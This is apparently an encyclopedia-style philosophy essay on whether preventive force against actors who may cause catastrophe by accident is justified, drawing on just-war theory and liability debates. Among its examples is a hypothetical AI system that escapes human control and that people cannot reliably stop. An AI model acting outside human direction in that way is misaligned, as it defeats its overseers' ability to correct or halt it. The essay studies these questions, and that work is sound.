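# Preventive war against actors who risk causing a catastrophe by accident

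## What does it mean to attack someone over an accident that has not happened?

A preventive war is one that a state starts when no attack is imminent, to avert a danger that may arise later. Usually the danger is that a rival who is arming may one day attack. But a state may also fear that a project could cause a catastrophe by accident, even though its owners intend no harm.

Suppose a government funds work on a dangerous virus to have a vaccine ready before the next pandemic. Scientists in the country next door study the laboratory's published plans and conclude that an escape could kill millions of people on both sides of the border. Their government asks for a halt, then offers to help pay for better containment. The first government's own experts review the warning. They think the danger is far smaller than the neighbour believes, and they expect the vaccine to save more lives than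 the work puts at risk, so the government continues the work. May the neighbour destroy the laboratory?

The laboratory's director is a good-faith actor, someone who intends no harm but whose activity could cause a catastrophe by accident, though she may be careless. The people an escape would kill have done nothing to bring it on themselves, and neither have the cleaners and clerks a raid would kill. Philosophers have discussed versions of this problem for environmental dangers. In *Ecological Intervention*, Robyn Eckersley (2007) argued that the case for force is strongest when several states intervene jointly in an environmental emergency that crosses borders, which she defended as "ecological self-defense". Nick Bostrom had argued more broadly in 2002 for readiness to strike where humanity's survival is at stake.

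### Preventive and pre-emptive force

A state attacks pre-emptively to stop an enemy attack that it believes is imminent. In *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, a 2026 podcast episode, the philosopher David Rodin, talking to Gildea, compares this to stopping a fist already raised. His example is Israel's first strike in the Six-Day War of 1967, which came when good intelligence suggested that its Arab neighbours were about to attack. He says many legal scholars found even that strike very questionable. His example of preventive war is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had not attacked the United States, but the American government feared that it was acquiring weapons of mass destruction and would use them at some point. The intelligence behind that fear turned out to be badly wrong.

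Rodin doubts that the difference in timing between the two cases matters most. He imagines a machine that kills its victim a year after someone pulls the lever. If the victim can only stop it now, the long delay is no reason to forbid defence, because the attacker has already begun the attack.

Accidents don't fit well into either pre-emption or prevention. A reactor whose cooling system will fail tonight is an imminent danger, but nobody is attacking, so force against it would not be pre-emptive in the sense just given. If a reactor is merely badly maintained, nobody can say whether the chain of events leading to a meltdown has started. On these definitions, force against a good-faith actor is always preventive, however close the accident may be. An emergency raid on a failing reactor therefore falls into the same category as the invasion of Iraq, and we cannot judge whether either was right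 from the category alone.

### Who creates the risk, and who bears it

An actor who has no malicious intent may still be reckless or negligent. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, reproduced in the institute's publication The ALI Adviser, defines both terms, and most American states use its classification of mental states. A person acts recklessly when she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when she should be aware of such a risk but is not. Both tests require a gross departure from what one could expect of a law-abiding or reasonable person in her position.

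Adding malice and faultlessness to recklessness and negligence gives four kinds of actor. A malicious actor wants the catastrophe. (The Code's term is "purposely"; Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop words like "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning.) A reckless laboratory director has read the report on her failing air filters and carries on. A negligent one never had the filters checked, though any competent director would have. A faultless one took all reasonable care, but the virus got out by a route that nobody had reason to suspect. The description "no malicious intent" covers the last three, but there is no reason to assume that we should judge them alike.

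The Code also has a category of acting "knowingly", which covers someone who is practically certain of a result without aiming at it. A government that is practically certain its project will cause a famine abroad is knowingly imposing a harm, so the famine would hardly be an accident.

Real actors are harder to classify than these sketches suggest. In the opening case, the director has heard the warning and honestly rejects it. She does not seem reckless, because she is not consciously ignoring a risk she accepts as substantial. Whether she is negligent depends on whether a reasonable person would have seen the danger, which is close to what the two governments disagree about. The neighbour will tend to see carelessness because it already believes the risk is large. Moreover, the Code concerns individual defendants, whereas a national project involves thousands of people. A minister may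 be reckless while the technicians under him are faultless, and bombing the project would endanger them all.

How much any of this should count is an open question. *Ecological Intervention* discusses the "willful or reckless" destruction of ecosystems and leaves out negligent and faultless destruction. *On Not Being Green about Ecological Intervention* (2007), a reply to Eckersley, raises the question of whether excusable ignorance affects the case for force but does not answer it.

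Four examples bring out what can vary.

A laboratory works on a pathogen that spreads from person to person. If a worker catches it without noticing and carries it home, everyone is potentially at risk, beginning with the people of the laboratory's own city.

The unsafe reactor stands near a border. Its cooling fails, the core overheats, and the wind carries radioactive material over the workers, the surrounding district and any country downwind.

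In the third example, a state cools the climate by spreading fine reflective particles in the stratosphere. The cooling could shift seasonal rains away from farmers in other countries, and warming could return very fast if the programme suddenly stopped. The poorest farming regions would have the least protection from either.

The last is a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) that it may be unable to control. Loss of control means the system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop it. If the system is capable enough, people everywhere are at risk, including the developer's own staff.

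These dangers differ greatly in size and in how well anyone can estimate them. For reactors, there are past accidents to study. Eckersley's clearest case for intervention was the threat of a meltdown on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986. *On Not Being Green about Ecological Intervention* responds by citing a 2006 study of cancer trends in Europe, which found no increase clearly attributable to the fallout, apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions. An increase too small to stand out in such statistics can still mean many deaths, so the study does not prove that the harm abroad was slight. It does suggest that a reactor accident is not comparable in scale to a pandemic. People fear that an AI system that escapes control could do much more harm than Chernobyl, but there has been no such catastrophe from which to estimate the odds.

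### What a justified war would require

Just-war theory is the body of thought that tries to say when war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. Its usual conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* sets out in similar terms, are these:

- Just cause: the war must aim to avert the right kind of injury.
- Legitimate authority: whoever wages the war must have the standing to do so.
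- Last resort: no less harmful means would avert the danger.
- Proportionality: the harm the war does must not be excessive in relation to the harm it averts.
- Prospect of success: the war must be likely enough to achieve its aim.
- Discrimination: those who fight must direct their attacks only at legitimate targets and spare everyone else.

The encyclopedia also lists right intention, meaning that the state must be pursuing its just cause and not using it as an excuse. This condition matters for accidents because a government that wants to cripple a rival's science could always claim to be worried about safety.

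Traditional theory recognises only two just causes for war, national defence (including the defence of an ally) and intervention against the very worst crimes. Preventing a laboratory leak is not obviously either. That may not rule out such a war, since the encyclopedia treats only last resort and proportionality as strictly required. On its account, a war that fails the other tests could still be the least awful option. The other conditions give reasons for or against fighting, and those reasons count in judging last resort and proportionality.

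Last resort and proportionality are easy to confuse because both weigh the harm of an action against the good it does. We judge proportionality by comparing the attack with doing nothing about the threat, and last resort by comparing it with every other option that has some chance of helping. Since nobody knows beforehand what will happen, the encyclopedia suggests that we start by multiplying each harm by its probability.

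Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the laboratory will cause two million deaths, an expected loss of 2,000 lives. A raid would kill 300 people and have an even chance of ending the danger, so it would save 1,000 lives in expectation. On a bare count of lives, the raid is proportionate. Now suppose the director would accept foreign inspectors, who would kill nobody and reduce the risk by 40 per cent, saving 800 lives in expectation. The raid would save 200 more but kill 300, so it fails the test of last resort even though it is more likely to end the danger altogether. If the director turned the inspectors away, the same raid could pass.

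Most philosophers would not only count the harms but also weigh them, giving more weight to harms that we inflict intentionally and less to harms that fall on people who are responsible for the threat. The dispute is over whether the second adjustment applies to an actor in good faith.

Writers often call last resort "necessity", but the word has two other meanings that can seriously mislead if they go unnoticed. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, uses it to mean last resort. He lists four conditions that philosophers generally agree justified self-defence must meet: the threat is unjustified, there are grounds to prefer the defender's interests to the target's, the force is proportionate, and the force is necessary to avert the threat. Meeting the necessity condition shows only that nothing gentler would work, and the other three conditions must also hold.

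The second meaning is the lesser-evil justification, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls a necessity justification. Ordinarily a defender would argue that the target is liable to attack, meaning that the target has, by their own conduct, lost the right not to be attacked when an attack is necessary to avert a threat and proportionate to it. An attacker who appeals to the lesser evil instead accepts that the cleaner in the laboratory keeps all her rights, but claims that it may kill her because millions would otherwise die. The lesser evil is a reason for using force, whereas last resort is a limit on it. An attack could be the only way to stop the project and still be wrong because it would kill too many people who had kept their rights.

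Necessity has a third meaning in law. A state that has broken an international obligation may plead a "state of necessity", claiming that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The wording resembles the moral tests, but the plea concerns legal responsibility and has its own conditions and exceptions. Proving that the laboratory was dangerous and that no one would listen would not by itself make the raid lawful.

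The philosopher Adam Betz, writing in 2019 about preventive wars over the environment, says that such a war "may be a necessary evil" if all gentler measures have failed. The phrase combines the first two meanings, which is reasonable because he wants both to hold. He thinks there is a just cause for such wars, but that they are probably unjustified all things considered, because at present they would be counterproductive and would harm many people who are not liable.

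### Sabotage, strikes and war

Betz thinks states should try remedies without coercion first, and then coercive measures short of war. Force comes in degrees. Sabotage is covert damage to a project, usually to its equipment or computers, by a state that hopes to escape blame. A limited strike is an open armed attack on a particular target, after which the attacker intends to stop. War is sustained fighting between armed forces. A moral case for a small amount of force may not justify more, because sabotage might injure nobody, while a war can kill hundreds of thousands of people who knew nothing about the project.

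The attacker does not decide alone how far the conflict goes. Sabotage may delay a project without changing anyone's mind about it. The scientists keep their knowledge, and their government still thinks the work is safe and now has a reason to guard the site. If the work resumes, the saboteur faces the same danger it has already judged intolerable, and an open strike is the obvious next step. The country that suffers the strike sees an unprovoked attack on a medical programme. It cannot be sure that the attacker will stop, and it may hit back to discourage a second strike.

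Rodin describes something similar between hostile states, where each side moves up the "escalation ladder" out of fear of what the other will do next, and each move confirms the other's fear. Two governments that merely disagree about a virus are not yet in that position, but the first bomb could put them there. If so, a government weighing a limited strike has to include the possible war in the strike's expected harm, rather than treat it as a separate decision for later. Anyone who proposes to deter risky AI projects by threatening sabotage faces the same difficulty.

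Eckersley wrote that it was hard to think of a credible moral or political argument against intervention in her reactor case. *On Not Being Green about Ecological Intervention* counters that the state with the failing reactor might still hold a fair share of the Soviet Union's conventional weapons and might use them.

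## How does this case differ from classic preventive war?

In a classic preventive war, a state fights a rising rival while it still has the advantage. Lee's *Preventive Intervention* (2007) suggests that most acts of aggression may have started this way, from fear of loss rather than hope of gain. Nobody suspects the government that runs the virus laboratory of planning an attack, so the standard arguments about preventive war may not apply in this case.

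### Fighting now or fighting later

In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban reduces the argument for preventive war to two claims: that the war protects something worth protecting, the state's own security, and that fighting now is better than fighting later, because the later war would be bigger and the state would be in a weaker position.

The first claim also applies to accidents, since the laboratory's neighbour wants to protect its people too. The second does not apply, because the laboratory's government plans no attack and there may never be a war if the neighbour does not start one. The classic argument compares a small war with a large one, but the neighbour has to compare a certain war with a possible catastrophe.

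The size of the possible catastrophe strengthens the case for force. Suppose a war now would kill 100,000 people and a war in ten years would kill 400,000. On a bare count of lives, fighting now is better if the chance of the later war is above one in four. If the alternative is instead a leak that would kill two million, the break-even chance falls to one in twenty, provided the war is sure to end the danger. But the risk assumed earlier for the laboratory was one in a thousand, which is fifty times too small to justify a war that would kill 100,000 people.

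Lee objects that the harm of fighting is certain while the benefit is speculative, because the feared event might never have happened. This objection applies to both kinds of war.

The argument for attacking no longer depends on the balance of power. A failing reactor in a weak ally endangers neighbouring countries as much as one in a strong enemy, and the ally may become safer as it grows richer and can afford repairs. As in classic preventive war, there may still be a closing window, since a project may be easier to stop before its owners finish it. With AI projects, both arguments can apply at once. A government that fears a rival's system will escape control may also fear that the system will work and make the rival stronger. Outsiders will struggle to tell which fear led the government to attack.

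### Why intent matters

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer rejects wars that merely preserve a balance of power, but he allows a state to strike before an attack is imminent if it faces a "sufficient threat". Such a threat has three parts: "a manifest intent to injure", enough active preparation to make that intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. This test is stricter than that of the jurist Vattel, who could count signs of past ambition and a growth in power. Walzer requires current signs of hostility and actual preparation for war, which excludes boasting by political leaders and ordinary arms races.

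Walzer's main example is the Six-Day War. He thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, though Rodin describes Israel's neighbours as about to attack. In the preceding weeks Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Delay favoured Egypt, because its regular army could stay on the border indefinitely while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Walzer argues that Israel's fear was just, since the danger was real and Nasser meant to create it.

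Walzer's test requires an intent to injure, which the operators of a failing reactor do not have, even though the reactor can present a real danger and waiting can make it worse. The test's second part, preparation, also depends on intent, because preparation counts only as a step towards carrying out a hostile purpose. Force against a good-faith actor therefore fails the test however likely the accident is.

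Whether this failure should be decisive depends on why intent matters. Intent is useful partly as evidence, because many states have armies that could invade a neighbour and a hostile purpose helps identify the few that will. For a reactor, a corroded pipe can serve as evidence instead, and inspectors can measure corrosion more reliably than spies can discover a leader's intentions.

Intent also helps determine who may be killed, and when the danger is accidental, nothing takes its place. Walzer contrasts soldiers who are "the present instruments of an aggressive intention" with soldiers engaged in legitimate, non-threatening activities. The laboratory's technicians fit neither description, because they serve no aggressive purpose but their work threatens people. Walzer ends by acknowledging that there are threats with which no nation can be expected to live. He meant threats from enemies,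 though a reactor close to meltdown might also qualify. Using force against it would need a separate justification, because Walzer's covers only threats of war.

### States disposed to aggression

Luban shares Walzer's worry that a general permission for preventive war would make war too frequent and too much a part of ordinary politics. But he allows an exception for what he calls rogue states. Such a state is militaristic, has an ideology that favours violence and a record of acting on it, and is growing more able to threaten others. Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s is his model. He argues that a state on that course is so likely to attack that we can call the attack imminent in terms of probability, even if it is years away.

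Only the potential victim may use the exception. Luban says the evidence suggested that Saddam Hussein's Iraq, if it had been developing new weapons, would have used them against Iran or possibly Israel. Either country might then have had a case for preventive war, but the United States would not. Shue (2005) nevertheless reads Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, and asks whether that policy makes the world safer or more dangerous for the United States.

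A good-faith actor has at most one of the four marks, a growing capacity to do harm. Luban also considers whether his exception could cover dangers other than armed attack. He reasons that a factory's toxic discharge can kill people just as state-sponsored terrorists can, so under a consistent doctrine the source of the harm would not matter. The only criteria would be how likely and how destructive the harm is, and whether the offending state is willing or able to remove it. But then a state that knowingly emits large amounts of greenhouse gas would become a legitimate target, which he finds dangerous and counterintuitive. He therefore excludes threats whose gravity does not depend on the target's deliberate acts.

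Luban leaves accidents out because including them would permit too many wars. He does not claim that deaths by accident matter less. Somemight reply that a rule limited to accidents that could kill millions would permit very few wars. Such a rule would not permit war over most toxic factories, but it might still permit war over greenhouse gases, which is Luban's awkward example.

Two other features of Luban's exception work differently for accidents. One is how it treats risk that adds up over time. If the yearly chance of an attack is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At 10 per cent a year, this passes 80 per cent after a little over 15 years. Luban thinks it would be absurd to call such an attack imminent. A yearly chance that low suggests that the rival does not intend to attack, and the high total reflects the chance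 that its plans will change or that some mishap will start a war.

The only danger from a reactor is an accident, so it makes sense to consider its cumulative risk over many years. A reactor with a 1 per cent yearly chance of meltdown has about a 26 per cent chance of melting down within 30 years if its condition stays the same, which is a serious risk. But its neighbours also have years to get it repaired, so the cumulative risk alone is not enough to conclude that war is the last resort.

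The other feature is that only potential victims may act. This still limits who may act against a reactor, because the fallout would reach only some countries. But a pandemic or an AI system beyond human control could reach every country, so any state could claim to be a potential victim.

### Pretexts and first strikes

Jeff McMahan's *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* begins with what he considers perhaps the most compelling objection to preventive war. If states accept the prevention of future aggression as a just cause, an aggressor can use it as a pretext for almost any war. Other states will then have more reason to fear an attack and to strike first. Preventive wars would thus reduce security everywhere.

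McMahan credits this reasoning to Luban, who explains how the fear arises. Under a permissive doctrine, each state may attack when it judges the risk high enough, and its rival cannot predict when that will be. The doctrine itself therefore makes the two states more dangerous to each other. Lee adds that a state holds back partly because it believes that doing so will keep it safe. Each preventive war weakens that belief, and it also means the next attacker can expect a milder international reaction.

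The risk of pretexts looks worse when the feared harm is an accident. A government that accuses a country of planning aggression must produce some sign of hostile plans, but to accuse it of endangering the world by accident, the government need only point to a reactor or a laboratory, which many peaceful countries have. The accused country could not rebut the charge by citing a long record of peace. It could invite neutral experts to examine the site, a defence it would lack against claims about its secret intentions. An inspection would expose a crude lie, but it would help less in a case like that of the virus laboratory, where competent experts disagree and an aggressor could quote the most worried of them.

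The laboratory's government has less incentive to strike first, at least initially, because it has no quarrel with its neighbour and would gain nothing by attacking it. That could change if states came to accept fear of accidents as a ground for war. The government would then have to expect a raid, and it might hide the work or rush to finish it, either of which could make a leak more likely. If both countries ran such laboratories, each would have a ground for attacking the other.

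Luban warns that governments may use prevention as a pretext for war, but he gives more weight to objections that hold even when they act in good faith. He argues that reasonable people disagree about remote threats and that leaders seldom think rationally when the stakes are very high. Both points apply to a feared pandemic at least as much as to a feared invasion.

### The price of peace

*Risking aggression* argues that global peace requires accepting some risk of suffering aggression. A hostile state that has not yet attacked still has its rights, and respecting them means living with some danger. Its neighbours may prepare their defences and do much else to prevent an attack, but they must stop short of war. The alternative is to pursue what Chris Brown, quoted by Lee, calls the "chimera of absolute security", which would lead to one war after another. Blum and Luban begin *Unsatisfying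 Wars* with a statement of that ambition, which they call hyperbole: President Bush's pledge in 2001 that the war on terror would continue until every terrorist group of global reach had been defeated.

A similar argument applies to accidents. States that run their own reactors and laboratories cannot reasonably demand that everyone else's be free of risk. Each accepts some danger from the others and gets electricity or medicines in return. This is fair as long as the risks are roughly similar, but much less fair if one country exposes the others to a danger many times greater than any they impose on it, especially if they get little of the benefit.

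The two cases also differ in what a state can do if tolerating the risk turns out to be a mistake. It can still defend itself if an aggressor attacks, but military force cannot reverse the spread of a virus around the world. The argument for tolerating risk is therefore weaker when an accident would be vast and irreversible, though it keeps most of its strength for smaller dangers.

A strong reason not to tolerate a risk is not by itself a reason for war. *Environmental Ethics of War* (2023) discusses harm to nature, including negligent harm, and concludes that when military aggression is not the cause of the harm, the usual criteria favour measures short of war.

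### The chance to change one's mind

Lee gives a further reason for waiting. The law holds people guilty of an attempted crime or a conspiracy only if they have done something to carry out their intentions. Some regard this as a practical rule about evidence, but Lee thinks it also reflects people's ability to control themselves and change their minds. He concludes that a state that has taken no step towards aggression should also have the chance to restrain itself or change its mind.

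McMahan disagrees. He imagines someone who is seriously considering a murder, which raises the intended victim's risk of being murdered from almost zero to 10 per cent. In his example, the only chance to stop the would-be murderer is now. McMahan asks why an innocent person should bear that risk to spare the person who wrongfully created it. He accepts that such cases are artificial, because nobody can detect a bare intention and there are usually gentler ways to prevent a crime.

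If the virus laboratory is already operating, much of this dispute no longer applies. Its director has made the choice that puts people at risk, and a leak could happen without anyone making another. McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through a freak event and heads for a pedestrian. He contrasts her with soldiers in peacetime, who would still have to choose to fight before they threatened anybody. In this respect the director resembles the driver, although nothing has leaked yet. Many dangerous facilities never have a serious accident, so she has put people at risk without making harm certain.

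The objection is still relevant in two ways. A developer that is only planning to build an AI system it may be unable to control has not yet made the dangerous choice and can still drop the plan. The director can also halt work that is already under way, and since she means no harm, she is more likely than an aggressor to stop if convinced that she is wrong. The last-resort condition therefore requires the neighbour to try persuasion while there is time, but the chance of persuading the director does not give her a right to go on endangering people until she has made up her mind.

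McMahan's reply does not fully apply here either, because it relies on the would-be murderer having wrongfully created the risk, and an honest director may have done nothing blameworthy. Her responsibility for the danger might still make her liable to attack, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Which differences favour force?

| | Classic preventive war | Accident by a good-faith actor | Effect on the case for force |
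|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The rival plans an attack or may come to plan one | The actor means no harm | Harder |
| Timing | The wrongful choice lies in the future | The risk may exist already, unless the project is only planned | Easier once the dangerous work has begun |
| Can threats deter? | Often, because the rival chooses whether to attack | They cannot deter an accident, but may discourage the work or make it more careful | Somewhat easier |
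| Who would be killed? | Soldiers in peacetime, and civilians near them | Scientists, technicians, other staff and people living nearby | Harder |
| Does the target share the danger? | It expects to gain from attacking | Usually, and its own people may suffer first | Harder |
| Would surrender or reassurance remove it? | Surrender might avoid the fighting, and credible guarantees might remove the fear | Surrender would not help, and only proof of safety would reassure | Mixed |

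Lee doubts that a classic preventive war could ever be a last resort, because there is usually time to negotiate, form alliances or strengthen deterrence. Alliances and armies do not prevent a laboratory leak, so the laboratory's neighbour has fewer of these alternatives to war. But it has other options, such as offering better equipment or sending inspectors, that would be useless against a determined aggressor.

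These alternatives are more promising because the target shares the danger. The director and her staff are willing to work in the laboratory, which shows that they believe it is safe, even if it isn't. Because they might be the first to die in an accident, they have a strong reason to listen to evidence that they are mistaken. An aggressor who expects to profit from war has no such reason. Climate cooling may be an exception, since the state that runs the programme could be far from the farmers who lose their rain.

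A country facing invasion could save many lives by surrendering, at the cost of its independence, but surrender would not protect it from a virus. This difference favours force, because the lives at stake do not depend on a decision to resist. The neighbour could still be reassured, but it would need to see that the air filters worked, because it never doubted the other country's peaceful intentions.

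An attacker would also need to achieve less when the target has no hostile intent. Lee argues that an effective preventive war against a future aggressor usually has to replace its government, because the danger lies in what its leaders want. The danger of an accident lies in the facility, so an attacker could target that alone, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Lee regards such a strike as a lesser violation of a state's rights than overthrowing its government, although he leaves open whether it would set a precedent for larger wars. *Environmental Just Wars* (2025) similarly argues that full-scale war to protect nature would probably be counterproductive, but that this is less true of drone attacks on specific targets, cyber-war or alternatives such as boycotts. However, a government could rebuild after a limited strike.

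The most serious difficulty is who would die. McMahan points out that even in a classic preventive war, attackers generally cannot reach the leaders who are planning aggression and must instead kill soldiers who may know nothing of the plan. He thinks many of those soldiers can still be liable to attack, because they chose to join an army and would fight if ordered to. A laboratory technician has made no comparable choice to take part in violence, and a cleaner has even less to do with the danger. McMahan thinks a preventive war that kills people who are not liable would have to avert harms of "near-apocalyptic" size to be justified.

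## Can people who intend no harm lose their right not to be attacked?

An attack is much easier to justify if the people it kills have lost their right not to be attacked. War involves killing people on purpose, and McMahan identifies four possible justifications for that. The people killed might deserve to die, have consented to it, be liable to be killed, or have to die to prevent a much greater evil.

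Neither desert nor consent explains how people could lose their right not to be attacked in a preventive war. If someone deserves death, there is a reason to kill her even if her death achieves nothing. But a preventive attack does not respond to any harm already done, so it can hardly be a punishment, and death would be hard to justify as a punishment for a laboratory director who means well. Some philosophers argue that soldiers consent to being targets once a war has begun, but McMahan knows of nobody who thinks they also consent to being attacked on their bases in peacetime. Similarly, laboratory staff don't consent to being bombed by taking a job that carries some risk of infection.

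The two remaining justifications, liability and the lesser evil, differ in how many people they permit an attacker to kill. If ten people will wrongly kill three others and are liable for that, the three may kill all ten when no less harmful defence would work. If the ten are not liable, an attacker may kill them only to save a greater number, and a much greater number if their deaths are the means of saving the others. The attacker also wrongs them and owes compensation, whereas liable people have no complaint. But people are liable to be killed only while killing them is necessary to prevent the harm. If closing a valve would stop the leak, nobody may kill the director instead, however responsible she is.

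### Responsible without being to blame

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) holds that people can be liable to attack without being culpable, though culpability makes them more liable. On his account, people become liable when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an action that the facts do not justify. A harm is unjust if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it.

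His main example is again the careful driver, whom he calls the Conscientious Driver. Suppose the pedestrian in her path can save himself only by blowing up the car. Neither of them has done anything wrong. McMahan sides with the pedestrian, because the driver chose to drive for her own purposes, knowing there was a tiny chance that she would lose control of the car. Either of them could have avoided the accident by staying at home, but the pedestrian did not expose her to a risk comparable to the one she imposed on him. McMahan admits that this difference is slight, but since one of them must die, he thinks it is fair that it should be the person who chose to take the risk.

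The pedestrian might have to accept some harm if he and the driver could share it. McMahan suggests that the pedestrian might wrong the driver by killing her if he could survive by injuring her and accepting a minor injury himself. Ford similarly argues that a defender must share the harm or risk equally with a threatening person who is not culpable, if both can then survive, and that this duty weakens as the person's culpability rises. For the laboratory's neighbour, this could mean paying for better containment or stockpiling medicines, even at considerable expense, rather than killing people who have done nothing blameworthy.

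The director of a careful pathogen laboratory resembles the driver, at least if a leak is coming, but not every faultless person does. McMahan also imagines a villain who ties a victim to a bomb and secretly rigs another man's mobile phone to set it off. When the man presses "send", he will kill the victim. He acts freely, but phone calls don't normally endanger anyone, and he could not have foreseen the harm. He is therefore not responsible for the threat and not liable to attack.

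Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, shows that this line is hard to draw. She compares the driver with a homeowner who, through an extraordinary coincidence, will kill his neighbour by switching on the hall light. Both would be surprised to learn what they were about to do, and if "foreseeable" only means "conceivable", both deaths were foreseeable. Burri proposes asking whether the activity comes with duties of care. Driving does, since nobody may drive untrained or drunk, whereas switching on a light requires no comparable precautions.

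Pathogen research and running a reactor plainly count as risky activities by this test, so it does not help the director that the virus will escape by a route nobody had reason to suspect. A gardener whose ordinary seedlings turned out to carry a deadly fungus would be more like the man with the phone.

### Innocent threats

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) goes further than McMahan. She imagines a truck chasing you round a meadow. If the driver hates you and is trying to kill you, you may blow up the truck with your anti-tank gun. She thinks you may also do so if a villain has drugged the driver into temporary madness. She thinks that if someone has pushed a fat man off a cliff above your sun deck, you may even move your awning so that he misses you and falls to his death on the road below.

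In her view, each of these people will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill him, so he has no right that you not kill him. Two of them are innocent, but that makes no difference. The drugged driver has a complete excuse for running you down, but he has no right to do it, so you have a right that he not do it. Thomson extends this reasoning to the falling man, though she expects more people to resist it there. A bystander who has no part in the danger keeps her rights, so you may not save yourself by diverting a runaway trolley onto her.

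The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks that an innocent man whose falling body threatens you is morally no different from a bystander. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, begins with an innocent person lying beside the path of a trolley that is about to run you over. You may not destroy the trolley with a grenade if the blast will kill him. In the second case, he is trapped inside the trolley. He is no more responsible for the danger than before, and Otsuka thinks that his location should make no moral difference. In the last case, there is no trolley, and the man himself is falling toward you. Otsuka concludes that you still may not kill him, because he still isn't doing anything.

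McMahan reaches the same conclusion by asking what it takes to violate a right. A falling boulder cannot violate your rights, even if it kills you, and a man thrown off a cliff has no more control over his fall than the boulder does. McMahan (2018) still maintains that bystanders and people who are not responsible for the threat they pose have not forfeited the right not to be killed.

Thomson can reply that the man inside the trolley won't kill you, whereas the falling man will. Otsuka's best response uses one of Thomson's own examples. A subway train is coming and the only refuge is an alcove in the wall, but entering it would crush the person already inside. Thomson agrees that you may not do this. Otsuka argues that it is just like destroying the falling man, because in both cases removing the person is what saves you.

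Jonathan Quong, whose objection Otsuka reports, argues that the person in the alcove has a rightful claim to the space he occupies, and you would be seizing it. You take nothing from the falling man, since you have no use for his body or his space. Otsuka responds by imagining a two-year-old in the alcove. Quong bases claims to space on people's capacity to direct their own lives, which a toddler hardly has, yet crushing her would be at least as clearly wrong as crushing an adult. This is a good reply to Quong, but it does not answer Thomson's simpler point that the falling man is about to kill you and the person in the alcove is not.

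The dispute affects fewer people at the laboratory than one might expect. It matters for a cleaner who has unknowingly caught the virus and never had reason to think the building was dangerous. If the people she was about to infect could save themselves only by killing her, Thomson's principle would permit this and Otsuka's would not. In practice they would quarantine her, which does not require her to be liable. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan considers a five-year-old whose genes make it more than 99 per cent certain that he will become a serial killer. If we may lock the boy up, we do so despite his rights, and we may have to go to considerable lengths to give him a normal and happy life.

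The three philosophers largely agree that people who knowingly take part in a risky activity can lose their right not to be attacked. Otsuka imagines that you offer your hand to a foreign dignitary, but a hologram makes you appear to be holding a pistol, so she draws her own to shoot you. Otsuka thinks you may kill her because, although she is blameless, she is responsible for what she is doing. He would say the same of the careful driver, and Thomson's principle leads to the same conclusion.

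### How much can slight responsibility justify?

Most people who work on a large project add very little to its risk, and Burri doubts that a small share of responsibility can make someone liable to be killed. She traces McMahan's view to the idea that it is fair to hold people to the consequences of their choices, and argues that this idea is not enough by itself. In her view, there must also be a moral reason for attaching this particular consequence to the choice, and the person must have known about the consequence and made her choice in a society that gave her real equality of opportunity. A technician who takes the only skilled job in a poor town, and has never heard that this could make her a legitimate target, fails the last two conditions. Burri suggests that culpability is a more plausible basis for liability if we want one that holds in unjust societies as well as just ones. A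 faultless technician would then not be liable.

Another worry is that everyone imposes risks on others, so if slight responsibility is enough for liability, people could become liable simply by living normally. McMahan himself gives the example of someone who goes out in public with symptomless flu and could infect a baby or a frail old person. He answers that denying the driver's liability has a worse result. If she keeps her right to life, it is hard to explain why she may not kill the pedestrian first to stop him from defending himself. Killing him seems unjust, since she created the danger. McMahan adds that liability comes in degrees, so less harm is proportionate against someone only slightly responsible. He also concedes that most of us have only weak intuitions about the driver.

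Any threshold he sets will create difficulties. Lazar has argued that McMahan's account of ordinary war faces a similar dilemma: if a little responsibility is enough to make someone a legitimate target, many civilians qualify, and if a lot is necessary, many soldiers don't. At the laboratory, a low threshold might include the electrician, while a high one might exclude everyone except the director and the minister who funds her.

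McMahan's argument about the driver is most convincing as a way of breaking a tie, when one of two people must die and nothing else distinguishes them. A raid on a laboratory is seldom like that, because the raiders would kill a number of people now to remove a danger that may never materialise. Even if the driver's slight responsibility is enough to justify killing her to save the pedestrian, a technician's slight responsibility may not count for much in deciding whether the neighbour may carry out a raid.

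Quong argues that people may sometimes protect themselves even against someone who is not liable to attack. This might allow the pedestrian to act in self-defence without implying that the driver has lost the right not to be attacked. It would be less useful for justifying a government's attack, because the pilots it sends would mostly be protecting other people. Thomson rejects the idea that only victims have a permission to kill. She says that whatever I may do to save my own life, I may surely do to save someone I love. If she is wrong and only victims have the permission, it would not obviously cover a pilot whose own life the laboratory does not threaten.

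### If the laboratory was safe all along

The director honestly believes that her work is safe, and she may have good evidence for it. To deal with such beliefs, McMahan borrows a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An action is justified in the fact-relative sense if it is justified given how things really are, and in the evidence-relative sense if it is justified given the person's evidence. A nurse who gives a patient poison from a bottle labelled as medicine, with every reason to trust the label, is justified only in the evidence-relative sense.

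McMahan holds that people are not to blame for an act that is justified by the evidence they have (evidence-relative justification), but that they escape liability to attack only if the facts justify the act (fact-relative justification). He describes soldiers who enlist for admirable reasons, expecting to fight only in just wars, while their government secretly prepares an unjust one. They are not culpable for joining, but he thinks most of them are liable to preventive attack. Some philosophers disagree and think that acting on good evidence also protects people from liability.

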